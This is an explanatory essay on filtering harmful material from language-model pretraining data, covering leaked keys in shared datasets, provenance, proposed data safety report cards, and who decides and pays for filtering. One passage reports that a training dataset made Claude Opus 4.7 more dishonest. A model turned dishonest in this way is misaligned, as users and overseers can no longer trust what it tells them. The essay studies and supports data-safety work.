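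Ye and colleagues found that 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried, so it is reasonable to look for these effects in the data. But each dataset had only about 150 examples, the effects were often modest, and some didn't reappear when the team repeated the training. Predicting the effect of one document in a pretraining corpus is much harder, because billions of other documents also influence the model.

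Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills that turned out, after release, to have made the model more dishonest. Anthropic could use that finding to improve the training of the next version, Opus 4.8, but a similar mistake in a pretraining corpus would cost much more to correct.

Developers can avoid some of the work of later corrections by saving each document's safety score, not just the decision to keep or delete it. They can then change the threshold without running the classifier again, though they still have to retrain the language model.

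### Borrowed datasets

Most of Marin's 25 trillion tokens came from a few publishers, including Nvidia, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI. Other teams use the same publishers' datasets, so a mistake in one dataset can reach many models.

Leaked passwords can be hard to remove from training data once a dataset has been copied. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI training data, and found 221,303 working passwords and access keys in 6,003 datasets. One key belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Somebody had pasted it into a chatbot along with some code, and the exchange ended up in a public collection of chatbot conversations that other people copied about 18 times. Deleting the key from the original collection would leave it in the copies.

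Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, makes tools for finding such keys, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. But the search included a test of whether the keys worked, so the count is fairly solid. Keys should be among the easiest things to filter out, because many have a recognizable format and a program can check them, whereas there is no such test for harmful text.

A team that uses another group's dataset also inherits that group's filtering decisions. According to Maini and colleagues, modern corpora are still filtered with a toxicity classifier from 2019. The team can run a better filter on what remains, but it can't recover harmless pages that the old one deleted. The team may also not know which pages were written by language models, and therefore which models' traits those pages might pass on.

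Marin's approach is the best documented remedy. Its catalogue records each dataset's source and license and, where possible, its exact version. Marin downloads the data from the original publishers and doesn't distribute its own copies, so if a publisher removes something, it disappears from Marin's later downloads too. But nobody can then exactly reproduce an earlier corpus that included the removed data.

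To remove a single harmful website from the training data, a team needs the page address of every document, not just a catalogue of datasets. Deduplication has to preserve those addresses, so if three datasets contain the same page and only one includes its address, the team should keep that copy.

### Data safety report cards

Datasets usually come with no summary of the harmful content in them. Maini and colleagues propose that publishers add a data safety report card with two parts. The first is the distribution of safety scores in a sample of the data, on the paper's 0-to-5 scale. The second is the number of phrases per million tokens that fall into 14 categories of harm, counted with a search tool that can quickly look up phrases in a huge corpus.

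The sample and the phrase search complement each other. From a sample of 100,000 documents, a publisher could estimate a harmful share of 1% to within about 0.06 percentage points. But if one document in 100,000 contained weapons instructions, the sample would probably include one such document or none. A phrase search covers the whole corpus, so it can find rare material if the publisher knows which phrases to look for. But it can't distinguish pages that promote suicide from pages that offer help to people considering it.

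A card can also make its dataset look better than it is if the publisher scores the dataset with the same classifier that filtered it, so an independent classifier would give a fairer result. The card would be more useful if it also gave the filter's recall in each language and the amount of text removed in each category.

Few publishers provide anything like this. Even the model cards described earlier leave out how much data the filters removed, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that such cards often omit the compute used as well. A plausible reason is that publishers gain little from a card and may invite criticism or legal trouble by counting the harmful pages they distribute. Unless publishers agree on a classifier, an honest publisher would also look worse than a careless one if it used a stricter classifier. Cost is unlikely to be the main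 reason, since scoring a sample takes little compute.

Dataset hosts and funders could change this by asking for a standard card with scores from the same public classifiers. Readers could then compare cards and notice when one is missing.

### Who decides what is harmful?

In *Safety Pretraining*, a few researchers wrote the scoring instructions that determined how classifiers judged 600 billion tokens. Maini and colleagues released their small classifier and hope it could become a standard. If it did, other developers would adopt a definition of safety under which even a brief mention of politics counts as slightly unsafe. Most users of the resulting models would have had no say in that definition.

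One answer is to share filters only for narrow categories that nearly everyone agrees on, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for weapons of mass destruction. For contested categories such as offensive language, publishers could leave the text in and release its scores, so each developer can set its own threshold. This division also fits the earlier evidence that deletion works better against specialist knowledge than against toxic behavior.

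Virologists and security officials may agree that a model shouldn't explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and still disagree about which virology papers to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports less success in filtering niche scientific topics than whole fields. A team may therefore have to choose between a narrow filter that works poorly and a broad one that also removes useful science. A data team usually makes that choice privately and under a deadline, while a public body could at least hear both sides first.

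### Who pays, and what if rivals don't filter?

Developers pay for filtering, but much of the benefit goes to people their models might otherwise have harmed. Computing is a small part of the cost. Most of it comes from staff, labeled examples in many languages, and losing customers to rivals whose models are better at virology. Public money could pay for shared classifiers and test sets so that each developer doesn't have to build its own. Governments already fund some of the research. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

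Competing models are a harder problem, because somebody who wants help with a weapon can use whichever open model is most helpful. One unfiltered model may therefore cancel the benefit of filtering all the others. Reflection used similar reasoning in its risk rating for Beam, which makes sense for a model no more capable than those already available.

The argument is much weaker for the developer of the most capable open model. If the best unfiltered alternative explains virology less well, filtering the new model withholds something nobody can get elsewhere. The benefit lasts until a rival releases an equally capable unfiltered model. That may not take long, but the delay gives governments and laboratories time to prepare.

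Rivals' choices also matter less for harms that nobody seeks out. A parent whose child uses a chatbot benefits if that chatbot is less likely to produce abuse, whatever other models do. A person whose phone number the developer removed from the training data also benefits, at least with respect to that developer's model.

For weapons-related knowledge, the best remedy is for the leading developers to adopt a shared filter. Filtering would then put each of them at less of a disadvantage to its competitors, and fewer unfiltered models would be available to misuse. It would also be easier to see which developers had declined to use the filter. But the developers of the strongest open models in every country would need to take part, and a single capable holdout could undo much of the benefit.
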